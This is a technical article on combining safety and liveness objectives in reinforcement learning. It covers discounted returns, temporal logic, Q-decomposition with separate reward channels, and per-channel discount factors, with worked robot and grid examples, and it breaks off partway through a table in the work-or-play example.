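# Multiple discounted rewards for safety and liveness in reinforcement learning, compared with exact value decomposition

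## Safety, liveness and discounted reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Many applications, especially in robotics, require the agent to avoid certain states forever and eventually reach certain others. Computer scientists call the first requirement a safety objective and the second a liveness objective. Combining both in one reward is hard, mostly because reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. Some researchers therefore keep several discounted rewards separate or vary the discount. Others replace sums of rewards with maxima and minima over time, which leads to exact value decomposition, a method of rewriting a complicated task's value function as a graph of simpler ones.

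### Decision processes and values

The usual model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of actions, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It may be random and may depend on the whole history of the run, though the simplest policies depend only on the current state. The learning agent does not know P and can only act and observe the resulting states.

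A reward function R(s, a) attaches a number to each step. Such a reward is Markovian, because it depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. The discounted return of a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.35 when it is ten steps away and about 0.005 when it is fifty steps away. One can read γ as the chance that the episode goes on for another step, as Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) do in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*.

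The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return of policy π from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

Vπ(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s, π(s), s′) Vπ(s′),

with the sum running over next states s′. The best achievable value V⋆ satisfies the same kind of equation with a maximum over actions:

V⋆(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V⋆(s′) }.

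Applying the right-hand side to two different guesses at the value function shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Because the discount γ is less than 1, repeating this step makes every guess converge to the same answer. Q-learning, the classic algorithm for an unknown P, relies on this shrinkage.

### Tasks as formulas

A reward describes a task only indirectly, through the behaviour that happens to maximise it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the task itself. The designer labels states with propositions such as "goal" or "hazard" and joins them with the ordinary connectives (¬ is "not") and with operators over time:

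- G p, "always p": p holds at every step. G ¬hazard forbids the hazard for ever.
- F p, "eventually p": p holds at some step, now or later.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it. The formula ¬hazard U goal asks for the goal with no hazard on the way, which makes it a reach-avoid task.
- GF p, "always eventually p": from every step of the run, p still lies ahead, so p holds infinitely often. A patrol robot that must keep returning to a checkpoint has a task of this form.

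Many papers write □ for G and ◇ for F. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, write the familiar mountain-car benchmark (get an underpowered car up a hill) as F goal, and the cart-pole benchmark (keep a pole balanced on a cart) as G ¬dropped. A policy's score is the probability that its run satisfies the formula, and late steps matter as much as early ones.

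The exact definitions of safety and liveness come from work on concurrent programs, where Leslie Lamport introduced the two concepts in 1977. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of infinite runs. P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite prefix with no continuation that satisfies P. The violation therefore happens at an identifiable step and cannot be undone. P is a liveness property if every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies P. So G ¬hazard is a safety property, while F goal and GF goal are liveness properties.

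Adding a deadline to a liveness property turns it into a safety property. For example, "reach the goal within 50 steps" is a safety property because an observer can tell at step 50 whether it has been violated.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology (safety properties are the closed sets of runs, and liveness properties are the dense ones), but the theorem can also be proved using only prefixes. For any property P, let C be the set of runs whose every finite prefix has some continuation in P. C contains P, and it is a safety property because a run outside C has a prefix with no continuation in P, so every continuation of that prefix is also outside C. Let L consist of P together with all runs outside C. The intersection of C and L is then exactly P. L is a liveness property because a prefix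 with a continuation in P has one in L, while a prefix without one has all its continuations outside C and therefore in L.

The formula ¬hazard U goal combines the safety property "no hazard before the goal" with the liveness property "the goal is eventually reached". The whole formula is neither a safety property nor a liveness property.

The theorem is about sets of runs and does not specify rewards. It still suggests two reward signals, because a designer can penalize a safety violation at the step where it happens, whereas a liveness violation has no such step, so the designer can only reward success when it arrives. But Alpern and Schneider also prove that, given at least two states, every property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties, so the existence of a decomposition is not by itself a reason to give each part its own reward. Splitting the requirement also does not split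 the control problem. Hsu and colleagues point out that there can be states from which a controller can reach the target or stay safe, but not both, because the two require incompatible actions.

In the same paper, Hsu and colleagues use "liveness" as engineers tend to, to mean the eventual completion of specified goals, such as delivering a passenger. They note that a robot can typically stay safe by never moving. Reaching a goal once, written F goal, is a liveness property, but the formal class is much wider and includes tasks that never end.

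### A robot with three choices

Consider a robot that must reach a goal without touching a hazard or having an accident. It has three options.

- It can wait for ever.
- It can take a short route, which enters a hazard at step 1 and the goal at step 2.
- It can take a long route, which reaches the goal at step 50 but, with probability 0.05, ends in an accident at step 5.

The long route is the best choice because it does the task properly with probability 0.95, while the short route and waiting both have probability 0. The two requirements are coupled, since the short route always reaches the goal and waiting is always safe, but no option achieves both with probability above 0.95.

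Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, the hazard or accident gives −c, and γ = 0.9. Waiting returns 0. The short route returns 0.9² − 0.9c = 0.81 − 0.9c. The long route returns 0.95 × 0.9⁵⁰ − 0.05 × 0.9⁵ × c, which is about 0.0049 − 0.0295c. This is higher than the return from waiting only if c is below about 0.166, and higher than the return from the short route only if c is above about 0.925, so no value of c makes the long route the best of the three.

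| Cost c | Waiting | Short route | Long route | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.720 | 0.002 | short route |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.360 | −0.010 | short route |
| 0.95 | 0 | −0.045 | −0.023 | waiting |
| 2 | 0 | −0.990 | −0.054 | waiting |

When c rises to 0.9, the best behaviour switches from driving through the hazard to doing nothing. Discounting leaves the goal at step 50 with 0.5 per cent of its weight and the possible accident at step 5 with 59 per cent.

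Littman and colleagues give a similar example in which discounted reward fails for a different reason. The first action passes through a bad state once and then reaches the goal. The second avoids bad states on the way to the goal, except that with probability p the agent enters a bad state and stays there for ever. With γ = 0.8, a goal worth 1 and p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 per step in a bad state makes the agent choose the second action. With p = 0.3, no penalty does. An agent stuck for ever incurs a discounted total of four penalties, so the second action's expected total is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 penalties, compared with 0.8 for the first action's single visit. Discounted reward penalises every expected visit to a bad state, although the task depends only on whether any visit occurs.

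Raising γ to 0.99 solves the robot's problem, since any c between about 0.43 and 12.1 then makes the long route best. But if the long route takes 500 steps, no c works at this γ, because c would have to be both below 0.13 and above 1.03. Alur and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the designer knows the states and actions but must fix the reward and γ before knowing the transition probabilities. Even for the plain task of reaching a goal, there are sets of states and actions for which every choice of reward and discount fails under some transition probabilities. In their construction, one action reaches the goal quickly but might miss it for good, and the other reaches it with certainty after a delay that can be made arbitrarily long. If the delay is long enough, the certain route has a lower discounted return than the risky one. The proof carries over to safety tasks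 and covers rewards that depend on the whole history.

That last clause is needed because memory fixes the robot example as it stands. If the goal gives a reward only on runs that have touched no hazard, the short route earns nothing for reaching it, and with c = 0 the long route is better. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025) uses a reward of this type, defined on states that also record progress through the task. The reward is −β for every step before the task is complete and −β/(1 − γ) for a violation, after which nothing more accrues. This penalty equals the discounted total for never finishing, so a violation at any step brings the total to −β/(1 − γ). With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, waiting and the short route both score −10, and the long route scores about −9.95.

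However, an agent maximising this reward maximises *discounted* success, so it may prefer a faster option that is less likely to succeed. If the robot had a fourth option that reached the goal cleanly at step 2 with probability 0.1 and crashed otherwise, that option would score about −9.19 and easily beat the long route. *Skill Machines* (2022), a method for composing learned skills into temporal-logic tasks, avoids this trade-off between speed and probability of success by assuming deterministic dynamics.

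Average reward per step is an alternative to discounting. Alur and colleagues show that a suitable average reward has the right optimal policies for reaching a goal once or avoiding something forever. For GF tasks, they show that no single reward scheme, even with finite memory, works across all environments, since a run can visit its target infinitely often but so rarely that its average is poor. Discounting also helps with learning. Littman and colleagues consider two actions that each keep the agent in a good state with some probability close to 1. If one probability is exactly 1 and the other is slightly less, only the first action can satisfy "always good", and no fixed number of trials is enough to tell them apart. Alur and colleagues prove more generally that, for safety and for reachability, no algorithm can guarantee in advance a limit on how often it will output a poor policy. Algorithms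 with such a guarantee do exist for discounted rewards. Littman and colleagues' remedy is to put the discount inside the logic by letting each temporal operator expire with a small probability at every step.

### Four meanings of "multiple discounted rewards"

The phrase comes from *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, where Sharpless, So and colleagues use it for a line of earlier work that they contrast with exact decomposition. It can mean at least four things, and the outcome for the robot differs under each.

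One approach is to separate the reward into a goal channel and a hazard channel, learn a value function for each with the same γ, and add the results. The short route has a goal value of 0.81 and a hazard value of −0.9c. For any given policy, the sum of two discounted returns with the same γ equals the discounted return of the summed rewards, so the three routes have the same returns as before. Separate channels may be easier to learn or inspect, but if no value of c worked with the combined reward, none will work with this method.

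Another option is to give each channel its own discount factor. With 0.99 for the goal, 0.9 for hazards and c = 1, the long route returns 0.545, the short route 0.080 and waiting 0, so the robot correctly takes the long route. It would also do so with γ = 0.99 for both channels, so this example is not evidence for unequal discounts. Unequal discounts can also make preferences inconsistent over time. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves from a few axioms of rational choice that channels can in general be combined into one Markovian reward only if their discounts are equal. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) shows a related problem in temporal logic, where the optimal strategy may need infinite memory if operators have different discount factors, and shows that using the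 same factor for all of them avoids this.

A state-dependent discount uses one reward and one value function. It weights the reward at step t by the product γ(s₀)γ(s₁)…γ(sₜ₋₁) of the discount factors of the states already visited. If the factor is 1 in every state until the robot reaches the goal or has the accident, the long route returns 0.95 − 0.05c and the short one 1 − c, so any c between about 0.053 and 19 gives the right choice. But a factor of 1 removes the shrinkage that guaranteed the Bellman equation a unique solution. For a robot that waits forever, the equation becomes V = V, which every number satisfies. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-state example in which such a spurious solution makes the wrong action look best.

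Finally, a designer can keep the channels separate and either rank safety above the goal or maximise the goal return under a cap on the safety cost, which can be zero. Sharpless and colleagues classify constrained methods separately, but these methods also keep a discounted reward apart from a cost. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), an unsafe step has a reward of minus infinity, so any policy with a non-zero chance of a violation has an expected value of minus infinity, and the value separates into one function for feasibility and another for return. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also aims for the best task return among safe policies.

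If no risk of a violation is allowed, the robot can take neither route and waits for ever. A cap of 5 per cent on the probability of a violation allows the long route, which is better than waiting at any γ. But if γ is 0.9 and the policy may randomise, the robot does better still by taking the short route one time in twenty and otherwise waiting. This policy also stays within the cap, and its expected goal return is 0.0405, compared with 0.0049 for the long route.

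## One value function per reward channel, added together

The simplest way to use several reward channels is to keep them apart while the agent learns and add their values when it acts. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed an agent built from subagents, each with its own reward function and its own learning process. Subagent k learns an action-value function Qₖ(s, a), the expected discounted return on channel k after action a in state s. A central arbitrator adds these numbers and picks the action with the largest total:

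R(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + … + Rₙ(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

All channels share one discount factor γ.

Each subagent reports a value for every action instead of voting for one, because a vote doesn't show how much reward its channel would lose under the other actions. Suppose one channel's values for three actions are 10, 0 and 9, and another's are 0, 10 and 9. The third action would get no votes, even though its values total 18 and those of the other two actions total 10 each.

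Later work applied this design to deep learning. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (HRA; van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) uses a neural network with one output head per reward channel. *RD²* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to find the channels itself.

### Two update targets

Each Qₖ(s, a) moves towards a target, which is the reward just received on channel k plus the discounted value of the next state s′. To compute that value, the designer must choose which next action a′ to use, and there are two main options.

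| Update | Target for channel k |
|---|---|
| Own-best | Rₖ + γ max over a′ of Qₖ(s′, a′) |
| Joint-best | Rₖ + γ Qₖ(s′, a⋆), where a⋆ maximises Q₁(s′, a′) + … + Qₙ(s′, a′) |

Ordinary Q-learning in each channel gives the own-best target, which HRA's basic version also uses. Sarsa, a variant of Q-learning that uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, gives the joint-best target whenever the arbitrator takes its top-scoring action. Russell and Zimdars showed that subagents arrive at a globally optimal policy with Sarsa but not with Q-learning. RD² also uses the joint-best target.

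The trouble with the own-best target is the maximum inside each channel. It makes Qₖ the return the agent would get if it devoted every later action to channel k. But the agent has only one body, and it cannot devote the same action to two channels that need different ones. Adding up the own-best targets gives

R + γ Σₖ max over a′ of Qₖ(s′, a′),

whereas the correct Bellman equation has the maximum outside the sum. A sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sum, and strictly larger when no single action is best for every channel. So the own-best update overvalues exactly those states where the channels conflict.

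### Three goals and an agent that never leaves

Consider a star with three arms. The agent stands at the centre, and at the end of each arm, two steps away, is a goal that gives a reward of 1 once. Each goal has its own channel, and γ = 0.9. A reward counts in full on the step that earns it, so a goal d steps away is worth γᵈ⁻¹ to its channel. (The earlier robot example applied one more factor of γ throughout, which does not affect comparisons.)

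With the own-best update, the agent scores its options at the centre as follows.

- Moving towards one goal keeps that channel on course, for a value of γ = 0.9. The other two goals are now three steps away, and their channels contribute γ³ = 0.729 each. The total is 2.358.
- Staying put delays every channel by one step, so each contributes γ² = 0.81. The total is 2.43.

The agent stays, and since nothing has changed at the next step, it stays forever. Even when placed one step from a goal, it returns to the centre, because returning scores 2.43 and taking the goal scores 1 + 2γ⁴ = 2.312.

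With n goals, the agent stays when

nγ² > γ + (n − 1)γ³.

Dividing by γ and rearranging gives (1 − γ)((n − 1)γ − 1) > 0, which for γ below 1 means

γ > 1/(n − 1).

The length of the arms cancels out. Two goals never trap the agent, three trap it when γ is above 0.5, and eleven trap it when γ is above 0.1. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives the same comparison for an agent in a grid with fruit on three sides of the agent and a wall on the fourth. When γ is above 0.5, the agent walks into the wall indefinitely.

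They call such a state an attractor. Random tie-breaking does not free the agent, because the agent scores staying strictly higher. It can also wander for ever among similar states instead of standing still. Two channels are enough to create an attractor if reaching one goal ends the run and forfeits the other. Staying then scores γ(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards, so at γ = 0.9 the agent waits for ever unless one reward is at least nine times the other.

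A hazard channel can also create an attractor. Suppose the agent is at a junction where it can either go through a hazard (−2) to a goal (+1) or wait. The junction's value is 1 in the goal channel, because the agent could go through, and 0 in the hazard channel, because it could wait. The sum is 1, the value of reaching the goal safely, which is impossible from there. An agent one step before the junction would pass up a safe reward of 0.5 for the junction's discounted value of 0.9, then wait there forever.

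Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors cannot occur if, for every channel, no action is worse than losing a turn. Some scheduling problems satisfy this condition, but navigation does not, because a step towards one place is often a step away from another. For deterministic tasks in which the agent can undo every action and no reward is negative, they prove that γ ≤ 1/(|A| − 1) is enough to rule out attractors, where |A| is the number of actions. This bound is conservative. In their three-fruit grid, which has four actions, it rules out attractors only up to γ = 1/3, although none appears until γ exceeds 1/2. The bound also does not cover hazard penalties, which are negative rewards. Lowering γ to 1/3 would make distant goals almost worthless, since a goal ten steps away would keep only about 0.005 per cent of its weight.

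The joint-best update removes the failure at any γ below 1. All channels plug in the same action a⋆, so their targets add up to

R + γ Σₖ Qₖ(s′, a⋆) = R + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

which is the ordinary Bellman equation for the total reward. Its only solution is the optimal value function. In the star, the best route reaches the goals at steps 2, 6 and 10, so moving scores 0.9 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁹ = 1.878. Staying for one step first scores 0.9 times as much, 1.690, and the agent sets off.

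### Why researchers kept the flawed update

The drawback of the joint-best update is that, to predict a⋆, each channel needs all the information that influences the agent's choice. A channel for one fruit could otherwise need only the agent's position and whether that fruit is still there. Laroche and colleagues' proof that the joint-best update is optimal requires every channel to receive the full state, and with less, even convergence is no longer guaranteed. Much of the own-best update's appeal is that it works with the smaller state.

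Laroche and colleagues measured how much easier own-best values are to learn than optimal returns. They computed both exactly for a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits and trained the same network on 1,000 examples of each. When used directly, the optimal returns gave much better behaviour than the own-best sums. But the own-best sums were easier for the network to learn, and easier still with a separate output for each fruit.

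HRA is designed to make this trade so that the agent can learn a good policy quickly. It was first tested on a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations, five of them filled in each episode. Each fruit gave +1, and an episode ended when the agent had eaten all five or after 300 steps. HRA had one channel per location. The baseline was a Deep Q-Network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. It used the same network as HRA but trained only on the total reward. HRA did clearly better. When the researchers removed inputs about other fruits from each head, HRA improved again and DQN got worse. The gain therefore came from training each channel on its own reward, not from the network's layout.

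HRA's best results on this task came from a third target, which averages Qₖ(s′, a′) over all actions, as if the agent would move at random from then on. Averaging is linear, so adding the channels' values gives the exact value of random behaviour under the total reward, and Laroche and colleagues show that this target has no attractors. However, it makes the agent too cautious near hazards. For example, an agent moving at random on a narrow bridge would probably fall off, so the trained agent avoids bridges that it could cross safely.

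The second test was the Atari video game Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. Every pellet, fruit and ghost had its own channel, and van Seijen and colleagues again used the values of a policy that acts at random. The program learned roughly 1,800 small value functions with around a thousand states each, whereas the whole game has on the order of 10⁷⁷ states.

| Player | Score, fixed start | Score, random start |
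|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm of the time, trained on 800 million frames, while HRA trained on about 150 million. Giving A3C the objects' positions barely changed its score, so better input does not explain HRA's lead. But HRA had a hand-made reward split, an added ghost penalty and two exploration bonuses, which A3C lacked. The scores therefore measure how well a carefully built set of channels could play in 2017, without isolating the effect of adding the channels' values together.

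Laroche and colleagues compared the updates in Pac-Boy, a simpler maze game with 75 possible fruit positions, each filled half the time, and two ghosts that move at random. A fruit gives +1 and touching a ghost gives −10. With the own-best update and γ = 0.9, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close, much like the agent in the star. With γ = 0.4, the same update was near-optimal. The joint-best update was also near-optimal with γ = 0.9, even though its channels saw only part of the state and the proof of optimality did not apply. The own-best agent with γ = 0.4 trained a little faster than the joint-best agent and tended to finish about 20 turns sooner. However, when the researchers added noise to the rewards, its low discount factor made distant fruits hard to detect, and the joint-best agent did better, even with a noise variance 100 times as large.

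### Learning the split

All of these methods need a reward that is already divided into channels. RD² learns this division for tasks where the designer knows that several sources of reward exist but the agent observes only their total. It trains a network to produce sub-rewards that add up to the observed reward. Each sub-reward should also depend on as little of the state as possible and on information that the others don't use. Without these last two conditions, the network could split the reward equally between two channels or assign all of it to one.

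Lin and colleagues first tried this in a small grid where finding a treasure gives +2 and bumping into a moving monster gives −2. An agent that does both at once gets a total of 0, the same as for an uneventful step. After training on totals alone, the network predicted separate rewards of 1.92 and −1.84 for the step with both events, and 0.11 and −0.15 for the uneventful one. It could detect the collision despite the total of 0 because the treasure and the monster have separate coordinates. If a goal reward and a hazard penalty depended on exactly the same features, the method would have no basis for separating them.

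On Atari games chosen because they have several sources of reward, the learned channels often matched recognisable events. In the driving game UpNDown, one channel responded to hitting flags and the other to jumping on cars. The researchers then trained the split and the channel values together, using the joint-best update. They compared the result with Rainbow, an improved DQN, and with the method from *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. That method had beaten Rainbow with two or three learned channels. RD² scored lower than both at first, because its early sub-rewards were noisy, but then learned faster. These results come from learning curves, each averaged over three runs.

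### Later critics with several branches

Later researchers have mostly kept the separate values and dropped the own-best update. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, learn the joint probability distribution of the channels' returns and use the joint-best action. They prove that the expected total converges to the optimal value, and their method beat HRA on Atari games. A joint distribution also contains safety information that separate averages lack. If an agent reaches the goal in half its runs and touches a hazard in half, its chance of reaching the goal without touching a hazard could be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how often both happen in the same run. The algorithm still chooses the action with the highest expected total, so it does not use this information to choose actions.

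In *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) let each channel learn on a different scale, such as a logarithmic one. Since logarithms need positive numbers, one version puts positive rewards in one channel and the sizes of negative rewards in another, which for many robots amounts to a goal channel and a hazard channel. All channels share the discount factor and the joint-best action. Fatemi and Tavakoli say a single channel's value then has no meaning of its own. That seems too strong when the values aren't rescaled. Once the joint policy has settled on one action per state, the joint-best equation for channel k is the equation for that policy's return on channel k. The hazard channel then gives the discounted penalty the agent can expect, which is useful to anyone inspecting the agent.

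*Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (AHRS; Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same layout to a different learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which improves a policy using data from that policy's recent runs. The critic, the network that estimates values, has one branch for each reward component, such as torque or speed, and each branch estimates the current policy's return on its component. No branch takes a maximum over actions, so the failure in the star cannot arise.

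AHRS adds a weight to each branch and changes it during training. Before training, a language model writes a set of formulas for computing the weights from each branch's recent returns. It then picks one every 100 epochs. In the full version, the language model also writes an extra reward component. HD-PPO, an earlier method, uses a single weighting rule written by people. The scores are average total rewards on simulated robots.

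| Task | PPO | HD-PPO | AHRS without extra reward | AHRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnymalTerrain (four-legged robot) | 22.26 | 23.25 | 23.47 | 23.64 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 9,503 | 8,852 | 9,562 | 10,118 |
| ShadowHand (robot hand) | 7,000 | 7,350 | 7,448 | 7,642 |
| Quadcopter (drone) | 1,268 | 1,291 | 1,297 | 1,344 |
| AllegroHand (robot hand) | 4,502 | 4,409 | 4,582 | 4,647 |
| Cassie (two-legged robot) | 1.55 | 1.61 | 1.69 | 1.67 |

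Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 6.48 per cent over PPO. Without the extra reward component, the gain in the table averages about 4.3 per cent, and the gain on Ant is well within the spread between runs. Picking the formulas at random did worse than plain PPO on three of the six tasks, so changing the weights does not help by itself. Separate branches alone should also make little difference, because with equal weights their combined signal is the same as for the total reward, apart from estimation error.

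These weights are also used to speed up learning, but they can reduce safety. One formula divides a branch's average return by the sum of all branches' averages, and the algorithm then adds 0.5. Applied as written to a goal branch averaging 3 and a hazard branch averaging −1, this gives weights of 2 and 0, so the hazard branch has no effect on the policy update.

### The weights still trade safety against the goal

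With the joint-best update, learning separate value functions for each channel leads to the same optimal policy as learning from the summed reward. Separation therefore cannot fix a badly chosen sum, and it does not help the robot with three routes.

This affected the Ms. Pac-Man program, which weighted each pellet's value at 10 and each ghost's at −1,000 to balance scoring and surviving. Each unweighted value lies between 0 and 1, so a difference of just over 0.01 between two actions in one ghost's value outweighs any possible difference in one pellet's. While the maze was full, the many pellet values together could offset the ghost values. When only a few pellets were left, the ghost values dominated and the program had difficulty finishing levels. More training made this worse. An early version's score rose to about 10,000 points, then fell as its ghost values improved. In Pac-Boy, an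 agent that tied for best also struggled to eat the last fruits.

The fix was to rescale the combined score of all edible objects to between 0 and 1 and reduce the ghost weight to −10. This version produced the best Ms. Pac-Man scores, but it is no longer a plain sum of channels, because the influence of one pellet depends on how many others remain.

A large safety weight also magnifies estimation errors. Fatemi and Tavakoli warn that even a small error in a heavily weighted channel can outweigh the others. If the hazard channel has a weight of 100, an error of 0.02 in its value shifts the total by 2, twice the value of a goal worth 1. A smaller weight would reduce the effect of the error, but it would also reduce the penalty for driving through the hazard.

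## A different discount factor for each objective

Besides a weight, a designer can give each channel its own discount factor, say γ₁ for the goal and γ₂ for hazards. The agent then maximises

E[g₀ + γ₁g₁ + γ₁²g₂ + …] − c E[h₀ + γ₂h₁ + γ₂²h₂ + …],

where gₜ is 1 at the step when the robot reaches the goal, hₜ is 1 at a step with a hazard or an accident, and both are 0 otherwise. The weight c sets how bad a violation is. The discount γ₂ sets how quickly a violation stops mattering as it moves into the future.

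### What discounting does to goals and to safety

In a deterministic system, discounting does little harm to a reaching task. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) give a run the score βⁿ if it first arrives in a target set at step n without having entered a failure set, and 0 if it fails or never arrives. They prove that if some policy can arrive safely from state x, the best achievable score is β^d(x), where d(x) is the fewest steps in which any policy can do so. Otherwise it is 0. So for every β between 0 and 1, the best score is positive exactly where safe arrival is possible. The discount also makes the agent take the fastest safe route.

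A positive value can prove that a state can reach the target safely. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) uses a target score r(x), which is positive inside the target, and a safety margin l(x), which is positive outside the failure set. It divides the state space into cells and computes a lower bound on the discounted reach-avoid value in each cell. A positive bound proves safe arrival for every state in the cell and limits how long it takes. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a target score of at most 1, a lower bound of 0.1 guarantees arrival within 21 steps.

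Safety on its own behaves differently, because there is no arrival step at which the scoring can stop. Suppose the value of staying safe is the worst discounted margin over the whole future, which is the lower limit of γᵗl(xₜ) over all steps t. The margin is bounded, so on a run that stays safe for ever these terms shrink towards 0, and their lower limit is 0. It makes no difference whether the robot passes a centimetre from the wall or ten metres from it. The whole safe set has the value 0, and no state in it has a positive value that could prove it safe. (Some discounted max-min equations avoid this by mixing the present margin into every update.)

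States from which a violation is unavoidable have negative values, but these can be very close to 0. If the violation has a margin of −1 and comes at step 500, its weight at γ = 0.99 is only 0.0066. A value estimate with an error of 0.01 cannot distinguish such a state from a safe one. The same error would also hide a goal 500 steps away, but missing a goal is only a lost opportunity, whereas missing a violation may lead the robot into a state where it can no longer avoid one.

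This is an argument for a hazard discount factor closer to 1 than the goal discount factor. An argument for a lower one is that many hazards are local, so a horizon of only a few steps may be enough to avoid an obstacle, and a low discount factor can speed up learning, as it did in Pac-Boy.

In a stochastic environment, the guarantee for goals is weaker because discounting trades the probability of success against speed. With β = 0.99, a policy that is certain to reach the goal after 69 steps has a value of 0.50, the same as a policy that reaches it immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise never does. The value is still positive whenever there is some chance of reaching the goal, but it no longer determines that probability.

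### A discount as a random horizon

A hazard discount has an exact meaning when a violation ends the run. Read γ, as before, as the chance that the mission goes on for another step, and let N be its random length. The probability that N is at least k is then γᵏ. If the first violation comes at step T, the discounted penalty γᵀ is the probability that the mission is still going at that step. Averaging over runs gives

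1 − E[γᵀ] = P(T > N),

the probability that the robot survives the mission without a violation. Yun and colleagues prove the matching identity for arrival, where the discounted value is the probability of arriving safely before the random horizon ends. The algebra for a first violation is the same.

The average of N is γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 steps for γ = 0.9, 99 for 0.99 and 999 for 0.999. The choice of γ can reverse a decision between two policies, for example when one crashes at step 1 with probability 0.1 and is safe from then on, while the other crashes with probability 0.001 at every step.

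| Discount | Discounted crash probability, single risk | Discounted crash probability, repeated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| None | 0.1 | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent prefers the policy that is certain to crash eventually. This is correct for a mission that ends after 99 steps on average, but badly wrong for the safety objective G ¬hazard. A designer who knows roughly how long the robot will run can set the discount factor to match. For instance, keeping 90 per cent of the weight on a violation at step 500 requires γ of at least 0.9^(1/500), or about 0.9998.

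This reading no longer describes a single mission when the two discounts differ. If γ₁ = 0.999 and γ₂ = 0.9, the average mission length is 999 steps in the goal channel but nine in the hazard channel.

### The robot with two discounts

For the robot that can wait, take the short route through a hazard or take the long route with its small risk of an accident, discounts of 0.999 for the goal and 0.9 for hazards give these returns:

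- waiting: 0
- short route: 0.998 − 0.9c
- long route: 0.904 − 0.0295c

The long route is best for any c between about 0.11 and 30.6. Comparing other pairs of discounts shows where the improvement over a shared discount of 0.9 comes from.

| Goal discount | Hazard discount | Values of c that make the long route best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | none |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.47 to 19.5 |
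| 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.11 to 30.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.10 to 18.2 |

Raising the goal's discount factor solves the problem, because the goal at step 50 then keeps 95 per cent of its weight. Changing the hazard's discount factor only moves the ends of the range. A shared discount factor of 0.999 also works, so here separate factors are convenient but add no expressive power.

Separate discounts also have a drawback that does not appear when the robot has only the three options. A real robot could also wait for a while and then go. Suppose it waits for 44 steps and then takes the short route, so that it enters the hazard at step 45 and reaches the goal at step 46. With discounts of 0.999 for the goal and 0.9 for the hazard, this plan returns 0.955 − 0.0087c. For every penalty c, that is more than the long route returns, because a certain violation at step 45 is penalised less than a 5 per cent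 chance of an accident at step 5.

When c = 1, the best delay is 44 steps. After waiting one step, the robot is in the same place with the same two discounts, so the best plan is again to wait 44 steps. If it replans at every step, it never leaves. If both channels use a discount of 0.999, each step of delay only multiplies the short route's return by 0.999. Waiting therefore never turns a bad route into a good one, and the long route remains best over the same range of c.

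### Work, play and a plan that never starts

Pitis gives a simpler example of the same failure. At each step an agent chooses to work or play. Playing earns 0.5 on a channel with a discount of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 on a channel with a discount of 0.9. Adding the two discounted returns gives these values.

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Play for ever | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
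| Work for ever | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

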